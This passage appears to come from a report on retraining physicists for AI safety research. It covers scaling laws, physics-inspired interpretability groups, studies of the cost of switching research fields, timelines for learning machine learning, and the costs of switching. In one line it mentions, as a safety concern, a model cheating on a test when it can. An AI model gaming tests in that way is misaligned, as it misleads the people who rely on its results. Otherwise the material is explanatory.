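Research taste, the ability to pick questions and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort, is the most valuable skill on the list and the least understood. Some of it is general, such as the habit of asking whether an experiment's result could change one's mind. The rest is specific to a field, such as knowing that an effect found in small models tends to vanish in large ones, or that three groups have tried an idea and quietly given up. The founding announcement of Resolution, a new research organisation, describes such judgement as tacit knowledge that people acquire through long experience and intensive mentorship. If most research taste is specific to a field, a physicist who moves to machine learning starts again with little of it. MATS does discount research experience in distant fields when it assesses applicants.

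### A law that looks like physics

The best example of physics habits paying off in machine learning involves two people already mentioned. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, the physicist whom Open Philanthropy had consulted in 2016, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* with nine co-authors, one of them Amodei. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each predicted the next token, a word or piece of a word. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss followed a simple formula:

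L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary, and N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of 16 per cent. A model with one billion parameters should have a loss of about 2.38, and a model with ten billion about 1.99. The first loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from about eleven equally likely options, and the second to choosing from about seven. Halving the loss by size alone would require a model roughly 9,000 times as large.

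Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with a slope of −0.076. A team can therefore train a few small models, fit a line to their results and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it.

Scaling laws resemble laws of physics in how much detail they leave out. The exact depth and width of the networks made little difference within a wide range, much as the pressure of a gas doesn't depend on the motion of each molecule. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws beside the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. Kepler's seem the best match, since he found the regularity in the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, which he would not expect outside physics. He adds that particular abilities are very hard to predict, and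 nobody could tell from the trend in the loss when a model would learn arithmetic.

This makes the law less useful for safety research, because safety researchers mostly care about particular abilities and behaviors, such as whether a model cheats on a test when it can. The law has mattered much more to capabilities research, where it gave companies a reason to spend heavily on larger models.

Later researchers kept the power law and changed much of the rest. Kaplan's formula lets the loss fall to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly, and his team knew that the line would have to bend eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula with a floor:

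L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

D is the number of tokens the model trains on, E is the loss that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. Hoffmann's team made a more important correction to how extra computing power should be divided between model size and data. Kaplan's team had concluded that with ten times the computing power, the model should be about 5.4 times larger and train on about 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by the square root of ten, about 3.2 times, the rule Amodei was quoting to Midha a year later. To check, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about as much computing power as DeepMind had used for its 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was better across a wide range of tests.

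In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues identified why the two teams had disagreed. Kaplan's team had left the last layer out of its count of computing costs, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start for the smaller models, and had not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. These were mistakes in the practical work of training, and the main idea, that a few quantities obey a simple law, survived. Inexperience with machine learning may not fully explain the mistakes, though, because Kaplan's co-authors included people with plenty of experience training networks, and they missed them too.

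### Safety research that came out of physics

Two small organisations have tried to do for AI safety what the scaling law did for planning budgets. Timaeus, founded in 2023, is the less purely physics-based of the two. Two of its three founders have master's degrees in theoretical physics, but one came to Timaeus from a health-technology start-up and the other from an algorithmic trading firm. The third was a doctoral student with a background in mathematics. The research agenda came mainly from Daniel Murfet. According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he was a professional mathematician in Melbourne whose work included some mathematical physics, and he left academia in early 2025 to direct Timaeus's research.

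The agenda applies singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe built from statistics and algebraic geometry. In a neural network, many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, so the lowest part of the loss is a flat valley instead of a single point. The theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum changes with ε. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. If the loss is a² + b², these settings fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a² and b has no effect, they fill a strip whose width shrinks as √ε, so λ is ½ and the model is only as complex as one with a single parameter.

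A physicist will recognise the next step as a trade-off between energy and entropy. Given n training examples, the theory scores each region of parameter settings by nL + λ log n, where L is the loss and λ measures complexity, and learning favours the region with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5, and a complicated one has λ = 10 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The simple solution has the lower score until n reaches about 4,200, after which the complicated one does. The model's behaviour then changes suddenly, even though the amount of data grew steadily. If this happens in real systems, a dangerous ability might also appear suddenly, and λ might give some warning.

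The theory describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings at once, whereas companies train models step by step, so the theory needs experimental support at each stage. Timaeus reported at the end of 2024 that a series of its papers had verified key predictions and that it could now apply its methods to models with billions of parameters. In 2025 it advertised for a research engineer to help turn theory into tools and scale experiments to around 100 billion parameters. The job did not require detailed knowledge of the theory, so even here the physicists wanted to hire engineers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, treats this approach as a separate branch, developmental interpretability, which studies how abilities form during training as well as how the finished model works.

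Physics terms can mislead when they are borrowed for machine learning. An early reader of Timaeus's announcement complained that people say "phase transition" when they have seen an S-shaped loss curve, although the term can also imply a claim about mechanism, which needs further evidence. A physicist who hears the term expects a precise theory behind it, but sometimes the only basis for using it is the shape of the curve.

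Simplex is a better test of whether physics itself carries over. Its co-founder Paul Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics and a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering, and spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, according to MATS. The other founder, Adam Shai, spent more than a decade in experimental neuroscience, where he recorded rats' brain activity. Riechers told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that his work on predicting the future from the past had nothing to do with neural networks at the time, and that neural networks had seemed unprincipled to him.

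He brought a theory called computational mechanics, which describes what information an observer must keep to make the best possible predictions. In a simple example, a machine is always in one of three hidden states and emits letters at rates that depend on the state. An observer who sees only the letters can't know the state, but can assign a probability to each one. The three probabilities add up to one, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle with a corner for each state. Bayes's rule determines exactly where each new letter moves the point. For some machines, the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

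Shai, Marzen and colleagues, including Riechers, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the letters such a machine produces, without giving it the machine's states. They then looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle and found the fractal. Riechers did this work as a MATS fellow. It is a very clear case of physics carrying over, because the theory predicted an unusual shape and the experiment found it. But it depended on Riechers knowing a particular theory that happened to fit, and most physicists have no such theory to bring.

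The doubts about Simplex concern whether results from toy machines apply to real models. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), by the Simplex team, addresses one of these doubts. A world made of five independent parts, each with three states, has 3^5 = 243 joint states, so tracking all their probabilities takes 242 numbers. Tracking each part separately takes only ten. The team found that transformers tend to track the parts separately, and start by doing so even when the parts are not independent and this loses information. These tests also used artificial data.

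In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Levinson, an independent researcher, looked for the same kind of shapes in Gemma 2, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, and found 13 candidates. A group of internal features can happen to fill out a triangle without the position inside it meaning anything, so he checked whether the position helped to predict anything beyond what single features could. It clearly did in three candidates for points near the corners, and in four for points in the interior. He calls this preliminary evidence.

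*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that computational mechanics identifies the states an ideal predictor should distinguish, but not what a network will do with sequences unlike any in its training data, which is the situation safety researchers worry about most.

By the end of 2026, neither Simplex's nor Timaeus's theory had changed how companies train their largest models. Astera, which funds Simplex, says Simplex is now scaling its approach to frontier systems. Timaeus has merged with part of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution, which Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* under its original name, Sequent. Resolution's founders admit that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected deep learning at frontier scale. In 2023, Amodei similarly judged that the theoretically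 minded people working on safety separately from AI development had not been very successful.

Funders remain interested. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in committed funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is more than four times the size of Redwood's, and it gives theorists somewhere to apply. But it will do little for most people who are retraining, because Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need much mentoring. Resolution also worries that it will take the few senior people everyone else is trying to recruit.

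Physicists have also helped in ways that involve no physics. Nate Thomas, who has published on condensed matter and quantum gravity, co-founded Redwood Research and ran it for two years, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. He now runs Constellation, an AI safety research centre. In MATS's terms, he looks more like an Amplifier than a Connector, and a field short of managers should want Amplifiers.

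### The pivot penalty

Kaplan, Riechers and Thomas all succeeded, and successes are the cases people talk about. Finding out what usually happens when scientists change direction requires counting those who didn't succeed as well. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this on a very large scale and found that a paper's expected impact falls as its authors move further from their earlier work. They called this fall the pivot penalty.

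They measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the researcher's earlier work. Suppose a physicist's earlier papers took 80 per cent of their references from journal A and 20 per cent from journal B, and a new paper reverses the shares. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of shares, treated as vectors. Here the cosine is 0.32/0.68, so the distance is about 0.53. It would be 0 if she had cited the same mix as before, and 1 if she had cited only journals that were new to her. A physicist's first paper on language models would presumably score close to 1.

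Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* describes an analysis of more than 25 million papers from 154 fields, published between 1970 and 2015, and 1.7 million US patents. A paper counted as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. Papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work had a 7.4 per cent chance of being high-impact, compared with 2.2 per cent for those that moved furthest from it. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty for moving further appeared in nearly every field, at every career stage, and among both productive and unproductive researchers.

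Researchers who change direction may be weaker to begin with, since those who are doing well may stay where they are. To account for this, the team also compared papers by the same researcher. Physics World reports that a person's low-pivot papers were 2.1 per cent more likely to be high-impact and the high-pivot ones 1.8 per cent less likely. These figures are probably percentage points. If so, the gap within one person's work is 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 points between the extremes in the whole sample, and about three quarters of the penalty would remain when ability is held constant. Timing could still distort this comparison, since people may change direction when their grants or ideas run out.

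### Covid-19 as a test of Amodei's premise

Amodei could accept all this and reply that his argument is about new fields, while most of those 25 million papers come from old ones, where he too would expect outsiders to struggle. In 2020 the pandemic created a new topic, and scientists from many fields rushed into it. Nobody had ten years of experience with the disease, so if accumulated knowledge counts for little when a subject is new, the penalty should have shrunk or disappeared.

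Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 papers on Covid-19 with 2.63 million others from the same year. The topic's newness raised everyone's citations, and Covid papers had more impact than average. Even so, the further researchers had moved from their previous work to write about Covid, the less impact their papers had.

This is the best available evidence against the premise, but it isn't decisive. Although Covid-19 was new, virologists and epidemiologists had been developing their methods for generations, and a physicist who fitted an epidemic curve in April 2020 was competing with people who had fitted dozens. In machine learning around 2016, many of the methods were themselves new. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether machine learning is now more like epidemiology in 2020 or machine learning in 2016. Its theory still resembles the young field Amodei described. But Kaplan's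 small errors suggest that by 2020 the field already required enough practical knowledge for people to make mistakes without it, and it has had almost seven years to accumulate more.

The Covid papers also appeared within months of the switch. Dashun Wang, one of the leaders of the study, told Physics World that changing direction is a disadvantage "at least initially". Once a physicist has written several papers on language models, those count as her earlier work, and the next one is no longer a pivot. The penalty therefore applies only to the first papers after a move, and someone who writes two weak papers and then thirty good ones has still made a sound decision. Anthropic, however, was presumably judging its physicists over years.

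Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report an outside reviewer's concerns about the earlier working paper. The rewards for unusual work may come too late for early citation counts to capture. The study also includes little on the benefits of pivoting, and its results might have been different if it had compared fields instead of journals. The reviewer still praised the data and the breadth of the result.

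Citations are a doubtful measure of work in AI safety. A team at a frontier company may adopt a method that few academics ever cite, and a paper may be cited often without making any model safer. Citations also depend partly on reputation, which a newcomer lacks however good the work is. Low citation counts can still reflect a real loss, because if colleagues overlook good work by someone they don't know, the field benefits less from it and its author has a harder time getting a job that depends on a trusted recommendation.

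### Physicists and students who changed subject

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) used the journals of the American Physical Society to measure how often physicists changed topic from one paper to the next. The most productive physicists switched less than average in the first twelve years of their careers and more than average after that. Those with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Read as advice, these results would favour people who already have an established career when they move. But all the moves were within physics, and the main analysis covers only the 3,420 physicists with at least fifty papers in those journals, which excludes anyone who left for machine learning after ten.

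Battiston and colleagues studied a broader group of 135,877 physicists, of whom 63 per cent were active in two or more subfields. On average, 82 per cent wrote their first paper in a subfield with a co-author who had already published there. This figure includes doctoral students writing with their supervisors, so it overstates how many experienced physicists had such help. In interdisciplinary physics, which people typically enter six or seven years into their careers, 26 per cent had no such co-author, against less than 10 per cent in particle physics. Experienced scientists can evidently manage without one more often than beginners, though even in interdisciplinary physics about three in four had one.

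The newest study, *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), looks at people earlier in their careers. It analysed 171,347 applications for doctorates at a large American university, more than a third of them from people whose last degree was in another subject. With grades and other qualifications held constant, the average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent. Among those who enrolled, it was associated with a graduation rate about 11 per cent lower at any given time. Changing subject had no clear effect on how much students published or how often others cited them, and those who changed were no more likely than the rest to produce exceptional work.

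These penalties are much smaller than the one Hill and colleagues found, as one would expect if the penalty comes largely from losing expertise and contacts, which students have not yet built up. The admissions committee had also picked the most promising switchers, and the university taught them the new subject for years, so Xiang and colleagues warn that the true penalty may well be larger than it looks.

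Their most useful result for AI safety is more tentative. The admission penalty was about three quarters smaller when at least one of an applicant's referees worked in the new field. The difference was statistically significant on two of their three measures of distance, but not on the main one. The result fits what AI safety employers say about trusted recommendations, and suggests that mentors help newcomers partly because others recognise the mentor's name.

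### How both can be true

Anthropic's experience and the pivot penalty are compatible because they concern different people at different times. Anthropic chose a few physicists out of many and kept them for years, while Hill and colleagues averaged over everyone who moved, at the moment of moving. If physicists' first attempts at machine learning are usually poor but vary widely, a company that hires only the people whose first attempts were good will see very little of the penalty, which will appear mainly in the work of the people it turned down.

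A retraining programme falls between the two. It can select applicants, but with less information than an employer who has seen a candidate's machine-learning work, because many applicants have not done any yet. It can also provide a mentor from the new field, as Wang recommends institutions do. Most of the physicists in Battiston's study had such a mentor. None of these studies tested whether adding a mentor reduces the penalty for someone who would otherwise have moved alone. The evidence suggests it might, but people who find good mentors may be better scientists to start with.

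The second premise of the argument for retraining therefore holds in a weaker form. Mathematics, modelling and data handling carry over well, which saves a physicist months or years of study. Knowledge of training runs doesn't carry over, and research taste does so only partly. This weakens the hope that senior physicists could soon supervise others, because a supervisor's main contribution is taste. It matters less for someone who joins as an Iterator under guidance, or as a manager who leaves technical judgement to colleagues.

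Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing how many physicists and how many computer scientists applied, how many of each it hired, and how both groups were doing after one year and after three. If the physicists started behind and caught up, both Amodei and Hill would be right, and the figures would show how long catching up takes.

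## How long retraining takes

Estimates of how long a newcomer needs to catch up run from six weeks to several years, mainly because people mean different things by catching up. Someone who can get a published algorithm to run is valuable to a team that needs engineers, but no help to one that needs its next research direction. Four thresholds cover most of what people mean by "productive":

| Threshold | What the person can do | A reasonable test |
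|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Turn a known method into working code and find out why it fails | Her version performs about as well as the published one |
| Contributing | Carry out part of a study that someone else supervises | The supervisor relies on her results without redoing them |
| Running a project alone | Take a question to a finished paper with occasional advice | She chose most of the experiments, and the conclusions hold up |
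| Setting an agenda | Choose questions that keep several people busy for years | Other researchers take up her questions |

The technical organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted people who could at least run a project on their own, but the stories that made retraining look quick are mostly about people learning to do implementation work.

### Six weeks in 2018

The best-known story is Daniel Ziegler's, which 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) describes in detail. In January 2018 Ziegler was a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning and wanted to join OpenAI's safety team. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led the team, what to study, and on his advice Ziegler and a housemate spent about six full-time weeks on deep reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score).

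They studied 20 to 30 papers from an OpenAI researcher's list of key papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. This took 40 to 60 hours, perhaps a fifth of the six weeks. They spent most of the remaining time writing and fixing code.

The first algorithm, the deep Q-network or DQN, learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total score that will follow if the program takes action a in situation s. After each move, training pulls the estimate towards

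r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the score from that move, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. They added prioritised replay, which replays the most surprising moves more often, and double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. They also implemented A2C, PPO and DDPG, which more directly adjust how the program chooses actions.

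The formula is short but easy to get wrong. One of their practice games was Cartpole, in which the program balances a pole and scores a point for every step it stays up. The game ends when the pole falls, so there is no future score to add. If the code still adds the second term, for future score, every estimate drifts to the same value, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. The training error falls almost to zero because the estimates are consistent with each other. A newcomer who trusts the error curve will think the run went well, even though the program can't balance the pole because no action looks better than any other.

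Ziegler and his housemate spent two to ten days on each algorithm, working on one while experiments ran on another. They tried each on an easy game before moving to harder ones such as Atari Breakout. When a program did badly, they reread the code and measured things like how random its choices were, rather than only adjusting the settings. They stopped working on some algorithms once they more or less worked, but kept improving their version of PPO until it nearly matched OpenAI's public one. To do this, they studied OpenAI's version for small details, such as how it rescaled its inputs.

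Ziegler got the job, but later wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and mathematics. According to *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he had already studied computer science at MIT, helped to prove that a file system would never lose data, and won a place on Stanford's machine-learning doctorate, from which he took leave after two weeks. At OpenAI he built and tested prototypes of other researchers' ideas. So the six weeks prepared an excellent programmer to implement ideas, and his new colleagues supervised his work from there.

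The same guide estimates, from the experience of people who have done it, that learning to implement and debug these algorithms takes at least 200 hours after the basics (five weeks of full-time work). This assumes someone who could pass a software engineering interview at Google, and the guide expects people with less experience to need longer. DeepMind's safety team once said, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, that it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

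### Brockman's two attempts

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took longer. He wrote in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* (2019) that he had wanted to learn machine learning for the company's first three years but had made little progress because his colleagues always needed his software skills.

Brockman first tried machine learning in July 2017, when OpenAI was building a program to play the video game Dota 2. He set out to train a network to imitate human players. He lost track of which code had produced which result, failed to archive results he later needed for comparison, and kept finding small bugs that had been corrupting his experiments. A colleague used his code as a starting point for one part of the program but soon got better results without it, and Brockman never tried machine learning on that project again.

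In November 2018 he set aside three months and decided to build a chatbot. He followed the language modules of a course that OpenAI had written for its own trainees, and wrote and trained two kinds of language model. Then he fine-tuned GPT-1, the company's first large language model, on conversations. It wrote long messages slowly, so he decided to store intermediate results instead of recomputing them, which meant making changes throughout the model. He threw away several attempts before it worked a few days later, and by then he understood how the entire model fitted together.

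After the three months, he felt ready for a real project, with two of OpenAI's leading researchers as advisers. Nine months after he began, he was "starting to feel competent", although he still needed practice at tasks such as setting a learning-rate schedule. On the scale above, he reached the implementing stage in three months and was contributing with some confidence by nine.

Brockman thought his main obstacle had been his unwillingness to be a beginner again. He may well be right, but the second time he also had three free months, a syllabus and a project of his own, any of which could have made the difference. His failure in 2017 does show that working among experts isn't enough. His colleagues were some of the best in the world, but he felt able to benefit from them only after he had learned the basics by himself.

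### Why a physicist's months are different

Ziegler and Brockman were already professional software engineers, but they lacked knowledge of machine learning and, to some extent, mathematics. A typical theoretical physicist knows the mathematics but lacks the software skills, so she would get through the papers Ziegler read faster than he did but debug more slowly. She would probably need more than his six weeks.

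OpenAI's residency is closer to the physicist's case, because it recruits established researchers from fields such as physics, mathematics and neuroscience. In an information session published by OpenAI (2025), the program's manager, Jacqueline Hehir, said that residents spend the first 60 to 90 days of the six-month program working closely with a mentor on an initial project, then move to one that matters to the company. That suggests it takes two or three months to become a solid contributor. This estimate excludes preparation, because residents must arrive with strong mathematics and programming skills, and Hehir described the technical standard as equal to the one for permanent staff. A physicist who first needs half a year to improve her programming should add that time to the estimate.

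An 80,000 Hours guide gives "less than a year" as the time exceptionally talented people need to move into the field, but it doesn't specify a threshold for having done so. It says others may need to build up their skills for "possibly several years".

### A month of basics in 2025

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, who supervises MATS fellows studying the inner workings of models, recommends spending at most one month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. Two hundred hours had been the minimum in the 2018 advice.

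The two guides ask for different things, though. Nanda assumes the reader knows some Python and introductory machine learning. He wants newcomers to learn just enough to begin small projects and pick up the rest as the projects require. He says academics in particular tend to spend months reading papers before they write any code.

One of his exercises shows what the basics involve. The learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small language model on them and records its internal activity, a long list of numbers, at one layer. She subtracts the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones, which gives a vector v. Then, while the model writes, she replaces its activity h at that layer with

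h + c·v

and asks another model to rate how happy the text sounds. A physicist will understand this in a minute. The difficulty is in details that the formula leaves out. The result depends heavily on the constant c, so she has to try many values. She also has to exclude the first token of each prompt, because models treat it strangely and it distorts the average.

After the basics, Nanda suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, the default is to drop the idea and try another. Research taste develops much more slowly, since it can take months to learn whether an idea was good. He advises beginners to ignore it at first and borrow a problem from a mentor or an existing paper. Scientists from other fields should expect to relearn at least some of their instincts, though he hopes they will do so faster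 than others. He also warns that most company teams want much stronger engineering skills than his guide teaches, and that these take far longer to acquire.

Nanda reports that newcomers with a mentor often publish at a leading conference within a few months. This is good evidence that they can contribute to research quickly, but weaker evidence that they can run a project alone, because a mentor who meets a fellow every week helps decide which ideas to drop. Nanda counts this help among the most valuable things he does for his own fellows.

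### Three physicists

Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, describes the fastest of the recent transitions. He went directly from a postdoctoral post in theoretical physics at Berkeley to Anthropic on 1 October 2024, without a retraining programme, as the company was starting research for the model it later named Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He writes that his research immediately affected the abilities of a frontier model, and he moved to Google DeepMind within a year. He was evidently contributing within months, but he doesn't say how much he had studied beforehand, so his total retraining time can't be worked out from this account. The research he describes was on capabilities rather than safety.

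A physicist who calls himself Mike wrote in *AI chased me from academia* (2026) that he needed more than two years to retrain. In 2023 he spent a week at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work. He was ready to solve mathematical problems but couldn't explain what his own problem had to do with AI safety. ARC's founder could make him understand the connection, but his sense of understanding it faded once the founder left the room.

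Mike then took a post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He spent much of 2024 with a nearby group that studies the theory of neural networks. He wrote papers that, he says, academics didn't much like and that were no use for safety. He went back to ARC for ten weeks in the summer of 2025, and by the end could explain its plans to outsiders. ARC offered him a permanent job. He tried to split his time between ARC in Berkeley and physics in Princeton, called this "a very bad plan", and in December 2025 decided to work at ARC full time.

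Some of the delay was not his fault, since he writes that in 2023 nearly everyone at ARC had a shaky grasp of the plan. He also spent a good deal of the time hesitating between two careers rather than learning. Still, his mathematics was useful in the first week, but he took about two years to understand why the problems mattered. Someone who can't explain why a problem matters can help solve it but can hardly choose the next one.

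*My Transition* is by an experimental nuclear physicist who was looking for any job outside academia, not specifically one in AI safety. He had always assumed that he could join a large technology company fairly easily if he kept writing code every day. When he started looking in autumn 2022, he found that he had taken a booming industry for granted. His experience shows that getting hired depends on the job market as well as on skill.

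### What coding agents change

An AI agent can now write any of the algorithms on Ziegler's list in minutes, so a newcomer can implement them in an afternoon if implementing only means producing working code. She still has to notice faults, such as when the error has fallen to zero but the pole the program is meant to balance keeps falling over. Ziegler learned to notice such faults by writing the code himself, and it is unclear whether today's newcomers can learn to check code without having written much.

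Nanda is optimistic. He was struck by how much better his fellows became within about six months, and he credits a good part of the improvement to better language models. He tells learners to use AI for code and explanations throughout, as long as they can explain the core of each technique themselves.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment on how AI assistance affects learning. The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not a library called Trio. They all did two programming tasks with Trio, some of them using an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. The engineers with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks (InfoQ, 2026). Those who used it to ask about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who let it write the code scored below 40 per cent.

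The comparison between the two groups is sound because access to the assistant was random. Comparisons between ways of using it are less reliable because the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able. The experiment also covered only one short session with a single library, so it doesn't measure the effect of directing agents for six months and seeing hundreds of results.

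*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had made the teams for the big international contests. Among recent users who reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards AI was associated with better performance in contests that forbid it. The proposed explanation is that qualifying rounds eliminate people who let AI practise for them, leaving those who use it to practise more. Scientists with doctorates have also been heavily selected, so they may resemble the contestants more than the ordinary users, but nobody has shown that their habits carry over to a subject where they are beginners.

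*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. About 37 per cent of the answers described work that had previously been out of reach, though these are developers' own accounts, collected at a company that sells such tools. According to the analysis, AI can supply a skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the developer has to supply the judgement. Similarly, a physicist with an AI agent can run experiments in her first week that she won't be able to judge until much later.

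AI agents have considerably shortened the time it takes to get a first result, but they have done much less to shorten the time it takes to get one that others can trust. They may indirectly help people develop research taste, since someone who sees three experiments a day gets more practice at predicting outcomes than someone who sees one, but only if they write down a prediction before looking at the result.

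*How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a recent guide by someone who made the career change, advises readers to allow about a year for learning and job hunting together. It warns that applicants to MATS and to ARENA, an engineering course, often face interviews in which they have to write good code without a language model. But Google DeepMind's safety team expects candidates to use agents, so a newcomer who applies to both kinds of program has to practise coding both ways.

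### People who did not make it

Nearly everyone quoted so far got the job. Brockman, Hehir and Mike were also recruiting for their organisations when they described how feasible the move is. People who gave up after eight months seldom write about it or get invited onto podcasts.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 physicists start retraining. Twenty would need six months to reach a given threshold, thirty would need a year, thirty would need two years, and twenty would never reach it. Their savings run out after a year, so the last fifty give up. The fifty who succeed take 9.6 months on average, so anyone who collects only their stories will conclude that retraining takes under ten months, even though half of those who started gave up after a year.

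Selection also affects mentors' reports. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, people who applied to work with him in 2025 first had to complete a research task of 12 to 20 hours. About 32 of them went on to a five-week paid trial, and about eight of those went on to the 12-week programme. If most of the eight publish within a few months, that is partly because they had already done well in two rounds of the same kind of work.

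In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a software engineer with three or four years' experience and hardly any machine learning describes a year in which he had a study grant, a place at MATS and a well-known mentor. Even with this support, he felt that he didn't get much done, and he changed research area. He describes most of the year as "flailing", although he may have learned more than he thought.

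*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) is bleaker. Its writer left software development for AI policy, took a master's degree and applied to every suitable opening, but didn't get a single interview, even though people in the field had kept saying how qualified the writer sounded. The case is weak evidence about physicists' chances, because the writer wanted to work in policy rather than research and lives in Canada, where there are few such jobs. But the writer got stuck after the training, which fits the shortage of posts described earlier. The writer advises readers not to rely on any one story and to look for a survey of everyone who attempted the switch. For physicists, such a survey would have to follow everyone who started and report how many had reached each threshold after six, twelve and twenty-four months.

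### A timeline for a physicist who knows Python

In the meantime, the pieces allow a rough calculation. Take a physicist with a doctorate who writes Python for data analysis and has never trained a network. She studies full time for five weeks if 200 hours are enough, or ten if weak software skills double the figure. She then does a 12-week fellowship, followed by a six-month extension of it:

| Stage | Weeks | Total so far | Threshold at the end, if all goes well |
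|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time study | 5–10 | 5–10 | Implementing |
| Fellowship | 12 | 17–22 | Contributing |
| Extension | 26 | 43–48 | Running a project alone |

The last line is the least certain. MATS extension fellows continue their own research with mentoring available, so the extension is a reasonable place to learn to work alone, but a fellow can finish it without learning to. Extensions last from six months to a year, and a full year would bring the total to 69 to 74 weeks. According to MATS, about three quarters of fellows continue into an extension. Some cohorts are also shorter than 12 weeks, such as the autumn 2026 cohort, which lasted about ten.

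A theorist who wants to prove theorems can skip much of the engineering. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points mathematicians and physicists to the Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time theory course. Mike's experience suggests that people doing this kind of work can apply the mathematics quickly but take longer to understand what the work is for.

Waiting is a large part of the timeline. MATS closed applications on 6 September 2026 for the fellowship that starts on 19 January 2027, more than 19 weeks later. That wait raises the total from 43–48 weeks to 62–67, or roughly 14 to 15 months. An applicant can do small projects while she waits, but she can't put off all her study until then, because the tests of coding and research taste come within weeks of the deadline. If she just misses a deadline, the next one is 13 to 20 weeks away, going by the three in 2026.

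Most applicants also fail at least once. MATS encourages them to reapply and says it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times. If a strong candidate has an independent one-in-four chance each round and keeps applying, she will be rejected three times on average before she gets in. With three rounds a year, that adds another year. Someone who gets a job directly, as Yao did, avoids all of this.

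The third premise of the case for retraining, that scientists can learn the rest in months, therefore holds for contributing to research. A good physicist can learn to do that in four or five months of actual work. Learning to run a project alone takes closer to a year of work, and well over a year by the calendar. Nobody has good figures for how long it takes to learn to set a research agenda, but most people probably need at least several years, even with a doctorate in another field.

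### What the switch costs

The financial cost depends mostly on what the person earned before. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher makes $70,000 a year. She gives up about $65,000 by going 48 weeks without that salary. MATS pays $6,400 a month, or $19,200 for the fellowship. If the extension pays at the same rate, she receives $57,600 in all and ends up about $7,000 worse off, before counting the free housing and meals.

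Retraining costs postdocs little, but it is expensive for the experienced software engineers whom many safety teams would also like to hire. Their median pay in the San Francisco Bay Area was $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. At that salary, the same 48 weeks would cost $205,000 in lost pay, for a net loss of about $147,000.

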